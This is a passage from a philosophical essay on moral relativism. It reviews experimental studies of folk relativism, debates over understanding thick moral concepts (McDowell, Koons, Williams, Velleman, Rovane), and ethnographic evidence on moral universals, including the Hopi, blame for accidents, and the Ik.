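In early psychological studies, most people said that one side in a moral disagreement must be mistaken. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that participants said this because they imagined both sides as people like themselves. Similarly, Americans might well say that two people who disagree about whether January is a winter month can't both be right, until they learn that one of them is in Australia.

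In one study, 223 students in New York read two cases. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In both, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. For some students, this second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their own college. For others, he was a Mamilon, from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an alien with no interest in love or friendship who mainly wants there to be more equilateral pentagons. The students then rated the claim that at least one of the two judges must be wrong, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Average agreement fell from 5.4 for Sam to 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

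The answers of 151 students in Singapore followed the same pattern, but less strongly. Who the judge was accounted for about 4% of the variation in their answers, compared with 16% in New York. Another 61 students, in South Carolina, considered all three judges and still gave them different ratings, so they apparently didn't think it was a mistake to treat the judges differently. People weren't simply reluctant to criticise a remote tribe. Students at Duke University mostly agreed that someone must be wrong when a Mamilon believed that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter (5.5), but mostly didn't agree when he condoned robbing a charity or breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital (3.3).

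Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, repeated the main experiment with 615 American adults and again found that agreement fell with distance, though it stayed slightly above the midpoint of the scale even for the alien. They suspected that many participants thought the Mamilon and the Pentar had misunderstood what happened, for example by taking the stabbing for a ritual to which the victim had agreed. Follow-up questions supported this, since participants were much less confident that the alien realised the victim didn't want to be stabbed. But distance still affected their answers after the researchers controlled for the misunderstandings they measured in all three conditions.

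Sousa and colleagues then rewrote the cases so that the child was healthy and the passer-by was innocent and unwilling. They asked 244 new participants whether only the judge who condemned the act was correct, both judges were correct, or there was no truth of the matter.

| Who condones the act | Sarkissian and colleagues, New York (1–7) | Sarkissian and colleagues, South Carolina (1–7) | Sousa and colleagues, repeat (1–7) | Sousa and colleagues, rewritten cases: only the condemning judge is correct |
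|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from the same culture | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 82% |
| A member of a remote tribe | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 74% |
| An alien | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 53% |

In a further experiment, they varied what the alien could feel and understand. When the alien felt no pain but understood that people hate being stabbed because it hurts, 70% of participants said that only the human judge was correct. When it didn't understand this either, 48% said so. The people of the valley understand that the puppy is in pain, so most participants would probably have said that these people were wrong about it. However, none of these researchers asked about a people who approve of nearly everything we condemn.

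Children may have to learn to treat distant judges differently. *Children's developing metaethical judgments* reports that 9-year-olds were more likely to say both sides could be right when one judge was an extraterrestrial, but that 4- and 6-year-olds were not.

These results weaken the claim that everyone immediately sees a disagreement on Moral Twin Earth, but they don't favour relativism over conceptual diversity. If I say "I am an epistemologist" and you say "I am not an epistemologist", we can both be right, because "I" refers to a different person each time. *Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* contrasts such pairs with "2,377 is prime" and "2,377 is not prime", which can't both be true. Someone who says that the classmate and the Pentar could both be right may think that "wrong" changes its content with the speaker, as "I" does, or that a single content can be true for one judge and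 false for the other. Dogramaci also doubts that we should rely on popular opinion, since ordinary people are in no better position than philosophers to know what aliens are talking about.

### Two codes and one choice

Suppose Dogramaci is correct, and "tavo" and "right" have different subjects. A woman who grew up in the valley and now lives among us speaks both languages fluently. She knows that giving water to a thirsty traveller is right and that sending him away is tavo, but she may still wonder which of the two words should guide how she lives.

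The philosopher Matti Eklund thinks this is a serious worry, because it seems that a people could apply all its moral concepts correctly and still be using the wrong ones. It is hard to say what "wrong" means here. If the woman asks in our language which concepts she ought to use, the answer will be our concepts, and if she asks in the valley's language which concepts it would be tavo to use, the answer may well be theirs. Eklund admits that he has trouble expressing his question. Dogramaci thinks there is no such question. He accepts Eklund's unflattering name for this response, "complacent", and says that we are free to feel lucky to have the concepts we have.

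He may be right that there is no further fact for the woman to discover, but she still has to decide what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual (2026)* makes this point about two communities with different words for what one ought to do. One community's word applies to killing one person to save five, and the other's applies to sparing the one and letting the five die. Even if both communities knew everything about the properties these words express, they would "still have a disagreement in action". Rovane likewise thinks nobody can embrace two separate moral worlds at once.

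The two codes conflict only when they apply to the same choice. The Aztecs and the ancient Egyptians, for example, never had to decide together what to do with a heart. But if the interpreter and the valley's guide are both at the well when the traveller arrives, he will either get a drink or not. They may agree that giving him water would be both right and neshi, but the interpreter will still try to give it to him and the guide will still try to stop her.

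Whether they have the same subject does matter to them, because it affects what they can achieve by arguing. If "neshi" means "wrong", the interpreter can try to show the guide that he is mistaken about the water. If it doesn't, he may have made no mistake, and she will have to bargain with him or get him to care about the traveller. Hare's missionary would be in the same position if the cannibals' "good" meant "takes plenty of scalps". He might persuade them to give up scalping, but not by proving that their best scalp-hunters weren't good in their sense of the word.

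## Understanding a morality without sharing it

Most unfamiliar moralities differ considerably from ours without inverting it. Suppose the interpreter leaves the valley and settles in a hill town, where people are kind to animals and fond of their brothers. They have a word of blame, "hesk", which has no equivalent in her language. Parents scold children for being hesk, and nobody wants to marry into a household known for it. After a few months her notebook contains these entries.

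| What happened | What people said |
|---|---|
| A man repaid a loan of grain a month early | Hesk |
| His cousin repaid a loan on the day it was due | Not hesk |
| A girl ran when a neighbour called her | Hesk |
| The same girl ran in a race at the festival | Not hesk |
| A widow wept when the neighbours brought her food | Hesk |
| She wept at her husband's grave | Not hesk |
| A family thanked the men who mended its roof | Hesk |
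| Another family gave the men a feast and never mentioned the roof | Not hesk |

Then the first lorry comes up the new road, and the driver offers a lift to a man walking to market. The interpreter can't tell from her list whether accepting would be hesk. An old woman explains that a household should never seem to need anything from outsiders. A man who repays a loan early looks as if the debt frightened him, and a girl who runs when a neighbour calls looks like the neighbour's servant. The interpreter can now guess that it would be hesk for the man to climb in and say thank you, but acceptable for him to take the lift if he first handed the driver a bag of apples.

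### McDowell on going on to new cases

John McDowell argued in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that she might never learn to make such guesses without some grasp of the concern behind the word. He was attacking the theory that a thick concept has two separable parts. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* attributes one version of this theory to Stevenson and Hare. In that version, someone who applies a thick word to an act says that the act has certain purely descriptive qualities, and approves or disapproves of it because of them.

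1. If "hesk" consisted of a description and an attitude, an outsider could learn to apply the description to new cases without even trying to make sense of the attitude.
2. She could do this only if hesk acts had something in common that she could recognise in purely descriptive terms.
3. They may have nothing of the kind in common. One act can't be hesk and another not unless they also differ in some ordinary way, but it doesn't follow that all hesk acts share an ordinary feature.
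4. If they don't, no list of examples, however long, will show her how to go on. She has to understand why the townspeople group these acts together.

As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, McDowell was drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add two. After 1,000, the pupil continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same as before. His earlier answers fit both his rule and his teacher's, so they can't show which rule he was following.

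A defender of the two-part theory could say that the old woman has supplied the descriptive part, "seems to need something from outsiders". But the townspeople need salt and buy it from a trader every month, and nobody calls that hesk. The interpreter can work out why if she sees what they are ashamed of, since a trader who has been paid has no power over them. The defender can add this to the description, and then add whatever the next exception requires. Nobody can say in advance whether the additions will end, and McDowell claims only that they might not. That possibility shows that the descriptive part need not be learnable on its own, but it doesn't prove that "hesk", "cruel" or any other word is actually like this.

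He also asks less of the interpreter than his critics sometimes suggest. She must try to make sense of the townspeople's shame, but she does not have to share it.

### Koons on creatures with other emotions

It is less clear what she could do if she had never felt anything like shame. Koons (2001), in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*, argues that creatures with different emotions could still follow one another's moral concepts, which Koons takes McDowell to deny by implication. Even if hesk acts have no descriptive feature in common, it follows only that nobody can apply the concept without having it, not that anyone needs a particular emotion to acquire it. Koons compares the concept of belief. Endlessly different machines might have beliefs with nothing else in common, yet we don't need any special feeling to recognise a belief.

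He also describes people who follow our moral concepts without sharing our concerns. Robert Harris, who killed for thrills, knew that what he was doing was wrong and didn't care. Successful swindlers and interrogators can understand feelings they don't have. But a swindler who predicts when his victim will feel guilty has tried to make sense of guilt, and McDowell asked for no more than that. Such people have grown up among the rest of us, hearing moral words every day, and most of them know what anger or humiliation feels like. A creature with no emotion like ours would be a harder case. Koons himself doubts that we can rule out concepts we could never grasp. Some stroke patients lose the concepts of left and right, and our whole species might lack concepts that are just as basic to other minds.

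Koons supposes that human beings occasionally do something that makes every Martian nearby run away screaming and kill itself. The Martians have a moral concept for such acts, but humans can't see what the acts have in common, so they can't predict the next one. Koons thinks that if a Martian warned a man in time, the man would be obliged to stop. If relativism followed from our failure to understand the concept, he could properly answer "So what?", which would plainly be a bad answer. The example is persuasive, but the man already understands one reason to stop, which is that the Martians will die. He doesn't need to think that their concept has any authority over him.

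In a harder case, a Martian tells a man that he ought to kill his mother, and justifies this with a concept no human can follow. The man says it would be cruel, which means nothing to the Martian. This time the man can't simply defer to the Martian. Koons points out that they can still argue about what he should do, for instance about whether his mother's wish to live is a reason to spare her. There may be a fact about who is right even if neither convinces the other. Similarly, a woman would still have blushed even if creatures that navigate by echoes denied that anything had happened and we could never persuade them.

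We could build the echo-locators an instrument that clicked whenever someone's skin turned red, but nobody knows how to build one that detects cruelty, so the comparison can't show that there are moral facts. Koons uses it only to show that relativism doesn't follow from a failure to understand or agree, and he seems right about that.

He also argues that people can understand words they can't translate. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan, a tribe believes itself superior to all others and calls some people "plonk". If a man is plonk, his interests count for no more than an animal's. An outsider who rejects the tribe's belief in its superiority thinks nobody is plonk, so she can't match the tribe's statements about plonk people with any sentences she holds true. She can still learn the word by living with the tribe, or from a long explanation. The anthropologist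 E. E. Evans-Pritchard, for example, explained "mangu", a word used by the Azande of central Africa, as a substance in certain people's bodies and the harmful influence it is supposed to send out.

Koons concludes that Davidson was wrong to treat a failure to translate as a failure to understand. A follower of Davidson could answer that the outsider understands "plonk" only because she agrees with the tribe about many other things, including what animals are and what pride is like. The example is a stronger objection to the idea that she must find the tribe mostly right about each individual moral word.

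### An observer who does not make the concept her own

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams, who accepted much of McDowell's argument, described a sympathetic observer who can report how people use a concept, anticipate what they will say next, and join in discussing difficult cases, although the concept isn't really his. Similarly, the interpreter might become the hill town's best judge of whether the lorry passenger was hesk, yet still borrow her neighbour's ladder without hesitation when she goes home.

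Williams draws an analogy with a school where only pupils are supposed to use certain names for the buildings. A visitor can know exactly which building a name refers to and report what the pupils say about it, but he can't properly use the name himself. Similarly, the interpreter can say that the townspeople consider the widow hesk, and that by their standards they are right. But if she calls the widow hesk in her own voice, she joins in the blame.

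To grasp the townspeople's concern, she has to know what goes against it, what satisfies it, and what someone who felt it would notice, but she doesn't have the concern herself unless she cares about such things in running her own life. The distinction isn't always sharp. After ten years in the town, she may blush when a neighbour insists on carrying her basket, while still thinking that the whole code deprives people of a great deal of kindness. She then has the feeling but doesn't endorse it, like someone who has given up a strict religion and still can't enjoy working on the sabbath.

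### Ways of life we could adopt and ways we could not

Whether the interpreter could make the concept her own depends partly on whether she could live as the townspeople do. Williams says that a way of life is a real option for a group if its members already live that way, or could do so in their actual historical circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Two ways of life are in real confrontation when both are real options for some group. If people know about both but at least one isn't a real option, the confrontation is only notional.

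The life of a medieval samurai, for example, is no longer a real option for anyone. A man today could buy the armour and learn to use the sword, but he would have no lord to serve, and nobody would treat him as a samurai except in a game. The hill town's code is a real option for the interpreter, because she could marry into one of the town's households. It may not be a real option for her whole country, where people depend on strangers for their hospitals, pensions and drinking water.

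Williams based a limited relativism on this distinction and called it the "relativism of distance". People in a real confrontation have to decide which outlook is better, because they might live by either, but in a notional one they may decline to call the other outlook right or wrong. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020) reports that Williams first made the argument in 1974 and hardly changed it afterwards, and criticizes it as seriously compressed in the wrong place.

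The argument needs another premise. Nobody who knows modern chemistry could go back to believing that things give off a substance called phlogiston when they burn, but we don't hesitate to call that theory false. Williams knew this, and thought ethical outlooks differ from scientific theories because they are not rival attempts to describe the same world. A moral realist will reject that premise. Williams also suspected justice might be an exception, so that we could still call an ancient society unjust even though nobody could now go back to it.

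In a real confrontation, Williams's relativism leaves people free to judge and to interfere. Lukes quotes his attack on a popular kind of relativism that does call for tolerance. On that view, "right" can only mean right for a given society, and it is therefore wrong to interfere with other societies. Williams called this "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy", because the "wrong" in its conclusion isn't relative to any society.

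Alldritt (2023), in *Fundamental Disagreement and Ethical Self-Consciousness*, reads Williams as treating the distance between ways of life as a spectrum, measured by what we could live by in good faith. A spectrum is more plausible than a sharp boundary, since someone who can't become a samurai may still take the samurai's loyalty as a model. But this distance is a poor guide to what we can understand. A historian may thoroughly understand the samurai's way of life, which she could not live by, yet be baffled by a new religion that her neighbours have joined and that she could join too.

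### Birth, death and sexual relations

Philosophers who think we can generally understand other peoples have tried to say what we share with them. In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), Peter Winch criticised Evans-Pritchard and others for treating Zande magic as a failed attempt at science. According to the *Synopsis of Winch*, he thought we have no category like the Zande one, and that it is up to us to extend our idea of what is intelligible to make room for theirs. This means seeing how the Azande make sense of human life. He thought any people's idea of a human life involves certain "limiting notions", above all birth, death and sexual relations. Customs concerning these vary enormously, but Winch held that the notions themselves must be central to every society's institutions.

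The synopsis calls these remarks "rather dark", but they suggest that the interpreter should find out what counts as hesk at weddings, births and funerals. She might learn that a bride's family must never ask for anything, or that the widow may weep at the grave because it was no disgrace to need her husband, a member of her own household.

She can use Winch's notions to decide which questions to ask, but not to predict what anyone will value. One people may honour the dead with monuments and another may never speak their names. Winch's notions would also be of little help with creatures that never died and reproduced by splitting in two. Lukes counts Winch among those tempted by relativism, but notes that Winch later denied ever having meant that nobody could criticise another people's way of living.

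### Berlin's human horizon

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin located the common ground in values. He thought there are many values, which often conflict, and nobody can live by all of them. But he held that their number is limited and that they all lie within what he called a "human horizon". In his view, anyone with enough imagination can see how a human being might pursue them, even if she finds the results repellent. Berlin denied that this made him a relativist, because he regarded these values as objective.

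In a late essay, "My Intellectual Path" (1998), he imagines people who worship trees. If they think the trees are divine, or symbols of fertility, he can understand them. If they worship the trees only because the trees are made of wood, and have nothing more to say about it, he doesn't know what they mean and can't communicate with them. By this test the townspeople are well inside the horizon, because most of us have at some time hated to be in someone's debt, but the pebble sorters seem to be outside it.

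However, Berlin can't say in advance where the horizon lies. Hume's narrator was sure that the morals of Fourli were beyond human nature, until he learned that they were those of the ancient Greeks, whom he had been reading about for years. When Berlin can't see the point of worshipping wood, the reason may be that human beings can't value such a thing, or only that he can't imagine how they could.

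### Velleman's need to be understood

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2015), J. David Velleman derives the common ground from our need to live with other people, rather than from what we value. He argues that we can live together only if we understand one another. We have to interpret other people quickly, so we start by assuming, as Davidson recommended, that they think and feel as we do. They assume the same about us, and we have to live up to it. If I get angry at things that nobody else minds, and laugh when everybody else is serious, people will soon give up trying to deal with me. Members of a community therefore converge on ordinary ways of thinking, feeling and acting. They can have a few eccentricities, but someone who laughs at manhole covers is too far from the ordinary to count as having even an unusual sense of humour.

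These ordinary attitudes determine what counts as a reason in the community. Velleman compares reasons to street directions. "Straight ahead" can be the right way to Washington Square only for someone facing the right way, and it makes no sense to ask for directions from no particular place. He thinks a fact can likewise be a reason only from within some community's way of life. In the hill town, the fact that a man would owe the driver a favour is a strong reason for him to keep walking, but in the interpreter's country it is hardly a reason at all.

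Velleman is therefore a relativist, but he expects us to recognise every community's way of life as moral, even if it is also horrifying. One reason is that human nature limits what people can converge on, since nearly everyone dislikes pain and separation and enjoys company. The other is that unplanned cooperation tends to favour arrangements that benefit everybody. For example, two people in a boat with one oar each settle on an effort that suits them both. Neither can leave the work to the other, as riders on a tandem bicycle may be tempted to do, because the boat would go round in circles.

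This would help explain why nobody has found a people like those of the valley. Admiring someone usually involves deferring to him and imitating him, which would be hard to reconcile with everything else people feel about a man who sells his brother. But the boat example assumes that both rowers are free to stop. In a galley, the officers may cooperate smoothly with one another while slaves do the rowing, and everyone on board knows what to expect of everyone else. Velleman can call the galley's code an appalling version of a familiar theme, since the officers still deal fairly among themselves, but this only makes such codes understandable and doesn't show that they would be rare.

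More controversially, Velleman concludes from his relativism that Westerners can't tell a Kikuyu mother in Kenya that she has reason not to have her daughter circumcised, unless they can find that reason in the Kikuyu way of life. He thinks they may well find one, because Kikuyu customs may conflict with one another. He also thinks it is worth talking to people who live differently, because we can listen to how they understand themselves and then find out whether this helps us to live more intelligibly at home.

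### Moral worlds with nothing to teach each other

Carol Rovane, who is also a relativist, doubts that this is always possible. In *Moral Dispute or Cultural Difference*, Rovane (2015) imagines being a retired Wall Street banker whose parents regret that she has no husband or children. In a village in the Punjab she meets Anjali, who married in her early teens, as her parents had arranged, and is already a grandmother. Anjali says everyone is obliged to defer to their parents' wishes, and the banker says she herself had no such obligation.

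Rovane argues that they only seem to contradict each other. Anjali is speaking of "katarvya", special duties that members of an extended family owe one another. The banker has never heard of katarvya, and means only that she didn't violate her parents' rights. Each comes to see that the other's beliefs are true and suit her circumstances, but neither adopts them. Neither learns from the other how to live, or tries to teach her. Rovane calls this "disengagement rather than disagreement".

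Elsewhere Rovane calls the beliefs of separate moral worlds "normatively insulated" from one another, but she doesn't assume that this is true of every foreign custom. A relativist can say that people who kill their daughters for the family's honour are wrong by their own standards, much as Americans came to see that their own principles condemned giving full civil rights only to white men.

People who live in different moral worlds, in Rovane's sense, can still understand each other's morality. The banker learns what katarvya is and why Anjali lives by it, so she reaches the third grade of understanding but not the fourth. The insulation between their worlds also seems unlikely to last. After a month in the village, the banker might decide that she owes her parents more than respect for their rights, and start calling them every day. Or Anjali's granddaughter might get a place at a university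 in New York, and have to choose between going and marrying the man her family has found. Both sets of beliefs would bear on her choice, so she would need some way of comparing them.

The interpreter would find it hard to establish that she had met a separate moral world. If she learns nothing from the townspeople about how to live, they may have nothing to teach her, or she may have mistranslated them or left too soon. To rule out these mistakes, she would have to understand both moralities well enough to see that no belief in one counted for or against any belief in the other. Anyone who understood them that well would also be well placed to notice connections between them. Koons makes the related suggestion that a third species might understand both the Martians and us and settle the dispute.

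Rovane can reply that she doesn't claim certainty. She recommends an "exploratory approach", in which people look for real disagreement before deciding whether there is any. But one clear case of learning would count against complete insulation, whereas years without one would be only weak evidence for it. Suppose the interpreter goes home and her brother, who has lost his job, won't accept money from her. Before she lived in the hill town, she would have told him not to be silly. Now she asks him to repair her roof, gives him dinner, and doesn't mention the money she has left in his coat. Rovane might say that the interpreter has learned something about her brother rather than about right and wrong, but the interpreter may think that she used to treat him badly.

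## What the ethnographic record shows

Anthropologists have lived among hundreds of peoples and written down what they praise and blame. In 1690 John Locke thought travellers' reports had already shown that almost every moral rule was slighted or condemned by some whole society. Hume thought all peoples shared the same basic principles, but neither man had a systematic way to check.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

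Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that every society will consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting possessions. A society that thought any of these bad would be evidence against the theory and would give Locke some support.

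The study used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies indexed by subject, and covered 60 societies that the archive's compilers had chosen as a representative sample. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of description, and at least one trained ethnographer had stayed there for over a year and could use the language. Searches for material on ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009. Two authors read them all and noted whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three then discussed their differences until they agreed.

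Curry and colleagues ended up with 962 judgements from 761 paragraphs, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired a man for stealing openly from others, because it showed he wasn't afraid of them. Seven other passages say that the Chuuk approve of respecting property. Curry and colleagues conclude that Hume was right and Locke was wrong.

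The result is so one-sided that a few coding mistakes would hardly matter, but it has many gaps. The coders looked for seven behaviours in 60 societies and found evidence in 264 of the 420 possible cases. They found praise for dividing disputed goods in only nine societies. *Gods are watching and so what?* points out, in connection with research on religion, that missing information is a familiar weakness of such archives. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs of text, which suggests that many of the gaps are due to thin reporting. If a society had despised fair division, an ethnographer living there would probably have mentioned it.

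The coding rules are a bigger worry. A paragraph that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as evidence of approval. But Hume's warning about words of praise applies to "loyalty", and an ethnographer whose hosts looked down on men who ran at a line of spears would have called those men reckless rather than brave. Some of the 961 favourable judgements may therefore come from the ethnographer's choice of words. This can't explain all of them, since the coders also counted descriptions of conduct. If people say it is shameful to let one's old mother go hungry, the ethnographer knows which act they condemn.

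The categories are also very broad. "Reciprocity" covers both taking revenge and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that honours a man for killing his cousin's murderer and one that honours him for making peace could both count as praising reciprocity. David Wong, the relativist who contrasts moralities of relationships with moralities of rights, pointed out when the study appeared that it could not measure how strongly each society held a value or what it did when two values conflicted, which are the differences his own theory is about.

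In another comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would falsify the theory. Curry and colleagues had said that people will call a cooperative act bad only when it gets in the way of some greater cooperation, and they explain the Chuuk thief roughly this way, saying that toughness outranks property. With enough ingenuity, one could explain away many awkward cases like this, but a people who condemned helping one's brother when no larger cooperation was at stake would still refute the theory. The coders found no such people.

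Bloom also complained that people moralise much that has little to do with cooperation, including sex, the treatment of the dead and hitting someone in the face. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly says that the theory neglects disgust. Curry and colleagues reply that harm is not a moral category of its own, because people condemn an assault but approve of punishment and self-defence. Whoever is right, the study didn't look for praise of cruelty. It would have included the man in the valley who sold his brother, as a negative judgement about helping kin, but not the girl who held a puppy in the fire.

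### Counting words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to the rest of the archive. They compiled lists of English words and phrases for each of the seven virtues and the corresponding vices, such as "kept her promise" and "free riders", and counted how often these occurred in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies. They then used the earlier hand coding to predict from the counts which values each paragraph contained.

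The computer's predictions agreed with the hand coding about 80% of the time, but this overstates how well it detected values, because most paragraphs don't mention any given value. Among 2,436 paragraphs that people had already coded, 138 concerned helping family. The computer picked out 579, 110 of them correctly. It also overestimated the presence of most values when the results were added up by society.

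| Behaviour | Judgements that it is good (Curry and colleagues) | Judgements that it is bad (Curry and colleagues) | Share of 60 societies, coded by hand (Curry and colleagues) | Share of the same 60, predicted from word counts (Alfano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 78% | 88% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 73% | 95% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 72% | 88% |
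| Being brave (the word count adds generosity) | 101 | 0 | 53% | 92% |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 0 | 58% | 92% |
| Dividing disputed goods | 17 | 0 | 15% | 58% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 90% | 85% |

Alfano and colleagues argue that the computer probably makes similar errors about all the societies, so the seven values should be about as common in the 196 new ones as in the original 60. That inference is reasonable, but it concerns how often ethnographers write about these subjects. As the paper acknowledges, the method gives the same score to "helping your family is morally good" and "helping your family is morally bad". The people of the valley, who talk about betrayal all the time, would therefore have scored very high on loyalty.

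Alfano and colleagues also went back and read some of the paragraphs, and this part of the paper is more useful. Bedouin in Arabia were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal from other houses, and took success as a sign of self-reliance. Among the Sarakatsani, Greek shepherds, even the victim admired an animal thief who got away with it. Alfano and colleagues think that these peoples value both courage and property, and sometimes put courage first. That fits the Sarakatsani well, because they still regarded the theft as illegal. It fits the !Kung of southern Africa less well. According to their ethnographer, they attached no value to fighting, their heroes were healers, and a violent or proud man was a misfit. They apparently didn't admire warlike courage at all, rather than admiring it but valuing something else more. They therefore differed from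 the Maasai about what to praise, although both peoples are easy to understand.

### The Hopi and their birds

Surveys like these can show that two peoples disagree, but not why. In the 1940s the American philosopher Richard Brandt did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, looking for moral disagreements that would remain if both sides agreed about the facts. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954) he reports that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One man told him that the birds sometimes got tired and died, and that nobody objected.

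Most of Brandt's American readers would have objected, and he looked for a belief that would explain the difference. The Hopi might have thought that birds felt no pain, or that animals received a reward after death for their suffering. He found no sign of either belief. If anything, the Hopi thought animals were closer to human beings than white Americans did. He cautiously concluded that the difference in attitude between the two peoples was basic.

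Brandt's account of Hopi children hurting birds in play is one of the best-documented cases of its kind, but it does not show a reversal of values. Nobody told Brandt that the play was good because the birds suffered, or held up the roughest children as examples. The Hopi he spoke to seem to have given the birds' pain little or no weight, where his readers gave it some. If so, the two groups differ in polarity of object only in the weak sense that one is against something and the other is indifferent to it. The Hopi attitude isn't hard to understand either, since plenty of people who would have stopped the children ate chickens without asking how the chickens had lived.

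The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubts that Brandt established even this much. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she argues that nobody has shown a moral disagreement to be "ultimate", meaning that it would remain if the parties agreed about everything else. Brandt would have had to show that the Hopi and his readers were judging the same act, with the same understanding of what the children were doing and what a bird is. People can't always state such background beliefs when a visitor asks. She also questions whether a few informants can speak for a whole culture, since members of a culture argue with each other about how to live.

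These are good reasons for caution, but if a fieldworker can never rule out a hidden difference in understanding behind an apparent disagreement, she can't rule out one behind an apparent agreement either. A report that people "respect property" might cover very different ideas of what owning something involves, and Curry and colleagues noticed much variation in who could own what. Moody-Adams's standard would therefore leave us unable to say whether peoples ultimately agree or disagree, which helps her against Brandt but doesn't support Hume.

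### Blame for accidents

Experiments can at least ask everyone to judge the same act. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, read short stories to people in two Western societies and eight small-scale ones, including hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners. In one story a man puts insecticide in the local water supply, either knowing it is poison or believing it is safe. In others a man takes someone's bag, hits a man in a crowded market or eats a forbidden food. People in Los Angeles almost entirely excused him if he had made a reasonable mistake. People in most of the other societies didn't, and in some they judged poisoning the water by mistake as harshly, or nearly as harshly, as doing it on purpose.

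In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue against concluding that some peoples ignore intentions, although Barrett had led the original experiment. They point out that the differences between societies depended heavily on the story. Particular societies' responses to particular stories accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the general tendency of some societies to care less about intentions. Every society treated self-defence and the need to put out a fire as excuses for hitting someone. People who depend on a scarce water supply may think it reckless to put anything in it, and so not regard contaminating it as a reasonable mistake.

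Researchers who searched ethnographic accounts of 146 societies found relevant information for 38, and classed 16 of these as holding people strictly liable for some harms, usually killings, whatever they had intended. Barrett and Saxe reply that such rules usually cover only certain cases. American courts also make the owner of a wild animal pay for any injury it causes, and make businesses pay for accidents nobody could have foreseen.

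In Madagascar, some people believe that incest makes crops fail and canoes overturn, even if the couple didn't know they were related. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that the whole community, including innocent people, then has to help repair the damage. But when Astuti and Bloch described a brother and sister who had been separated since birth and slept together without knowing they were related, their informants said the pair were not at fault. The informants also distinguished a man who knocks over a neighbour's bucket by accident from one who kicks it on purpose. The first apologises and replaces the bucket if it breaks, while the second may have to appear before the village assembly.

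In *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, Sousa and Swiney (2016) say that we should separate three judgements: that an act is wrong because it breaks a rule, that a person is culpable for it, and that someone is liable to make repairs or suffer a penalty. If a guest trips and breaks a vase, we may think he has done something he shouldn't have and owes his host a new one, without thinking any worse of him. Intentions matter most to culpability. On this account, the Malagasy can hold a community liable for incest while blaming nobody.

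None of these findings shows a reversal of polarity. The societies differ in when they blame people for a harm and in who must pay for it, but the reports describe none that praised a man for poisoning the water. The closest case is hitting an attacker in self-defence, which some societies thought praiseworthy and others only excused. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that the conditions for blame also vary within societies. People tended to condemn an act less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it.

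The distinction between blame and liability should worry the interpreter, who took apology and making amends as signs that "neshi" was a word of blame. If people in her village compensate their neighbours for pure accidents, "neshi" might mean only "owing something". She would have to find out whether they also think less of the person who makes amends.

### The Ik

Lukes relied on Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, whom Turnbull lived with in north-eastern Uganda during a drought in the mid-1960s. In *The Mountain People* (1972), Turnbull described them as a people who had given up kindness. He wrote that parents turned their children out at about the age of three to find their own food, and that the young took food from the mouths of the old. In one incident he described, men watched eagerly as a baby crawled towards a fire, and laughed when it put its hand in the coals. Turnbull also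 asked about "marang", the Ik word for "good", and reported that goodness meant having food and a good man was one with a full stomach.

The German linguist Bernd Heine worked among the Ik in 1983 and published a very different account from Turnbull's. He found that Turnbull had known little of the language and had relied partly on informants who weren't Ik. Turnbull had taken the Ik for hunters whom the government had driven off their land, but Heine found that they were mainly farmers. The people he met were so unlike those in Turnbull's book that he sometimes felt he was studying a different people.

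More recently, the anthropologist Cathryn Townsend and her colleagues had Ik villagers play the dictator game, in which a player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another person. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020) reports that the Ik gave about as much as people elsewhere do. Ik villagers also had a saying, "tomora marang", which means that it is good to share. Townsend and her colleagues accept that Turnbull may have seen much of the selfishness he described, but they attribute it to the famine. If they are right, he was wrong to treat it as Ik culture, and he also misunderstood the word "marang".

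Even if Turnbull had been right about everything, the Ik would still have recognised obligations. He describes neighbours who pressed unwanted help on a man so that he would owe them something, which makes sense only if people were expected to return favours. Calling a man with a full stomach a "good man" need not have been moral praise, since English speakers also say that a rich man is "well off" or "doing well" without praising his character.

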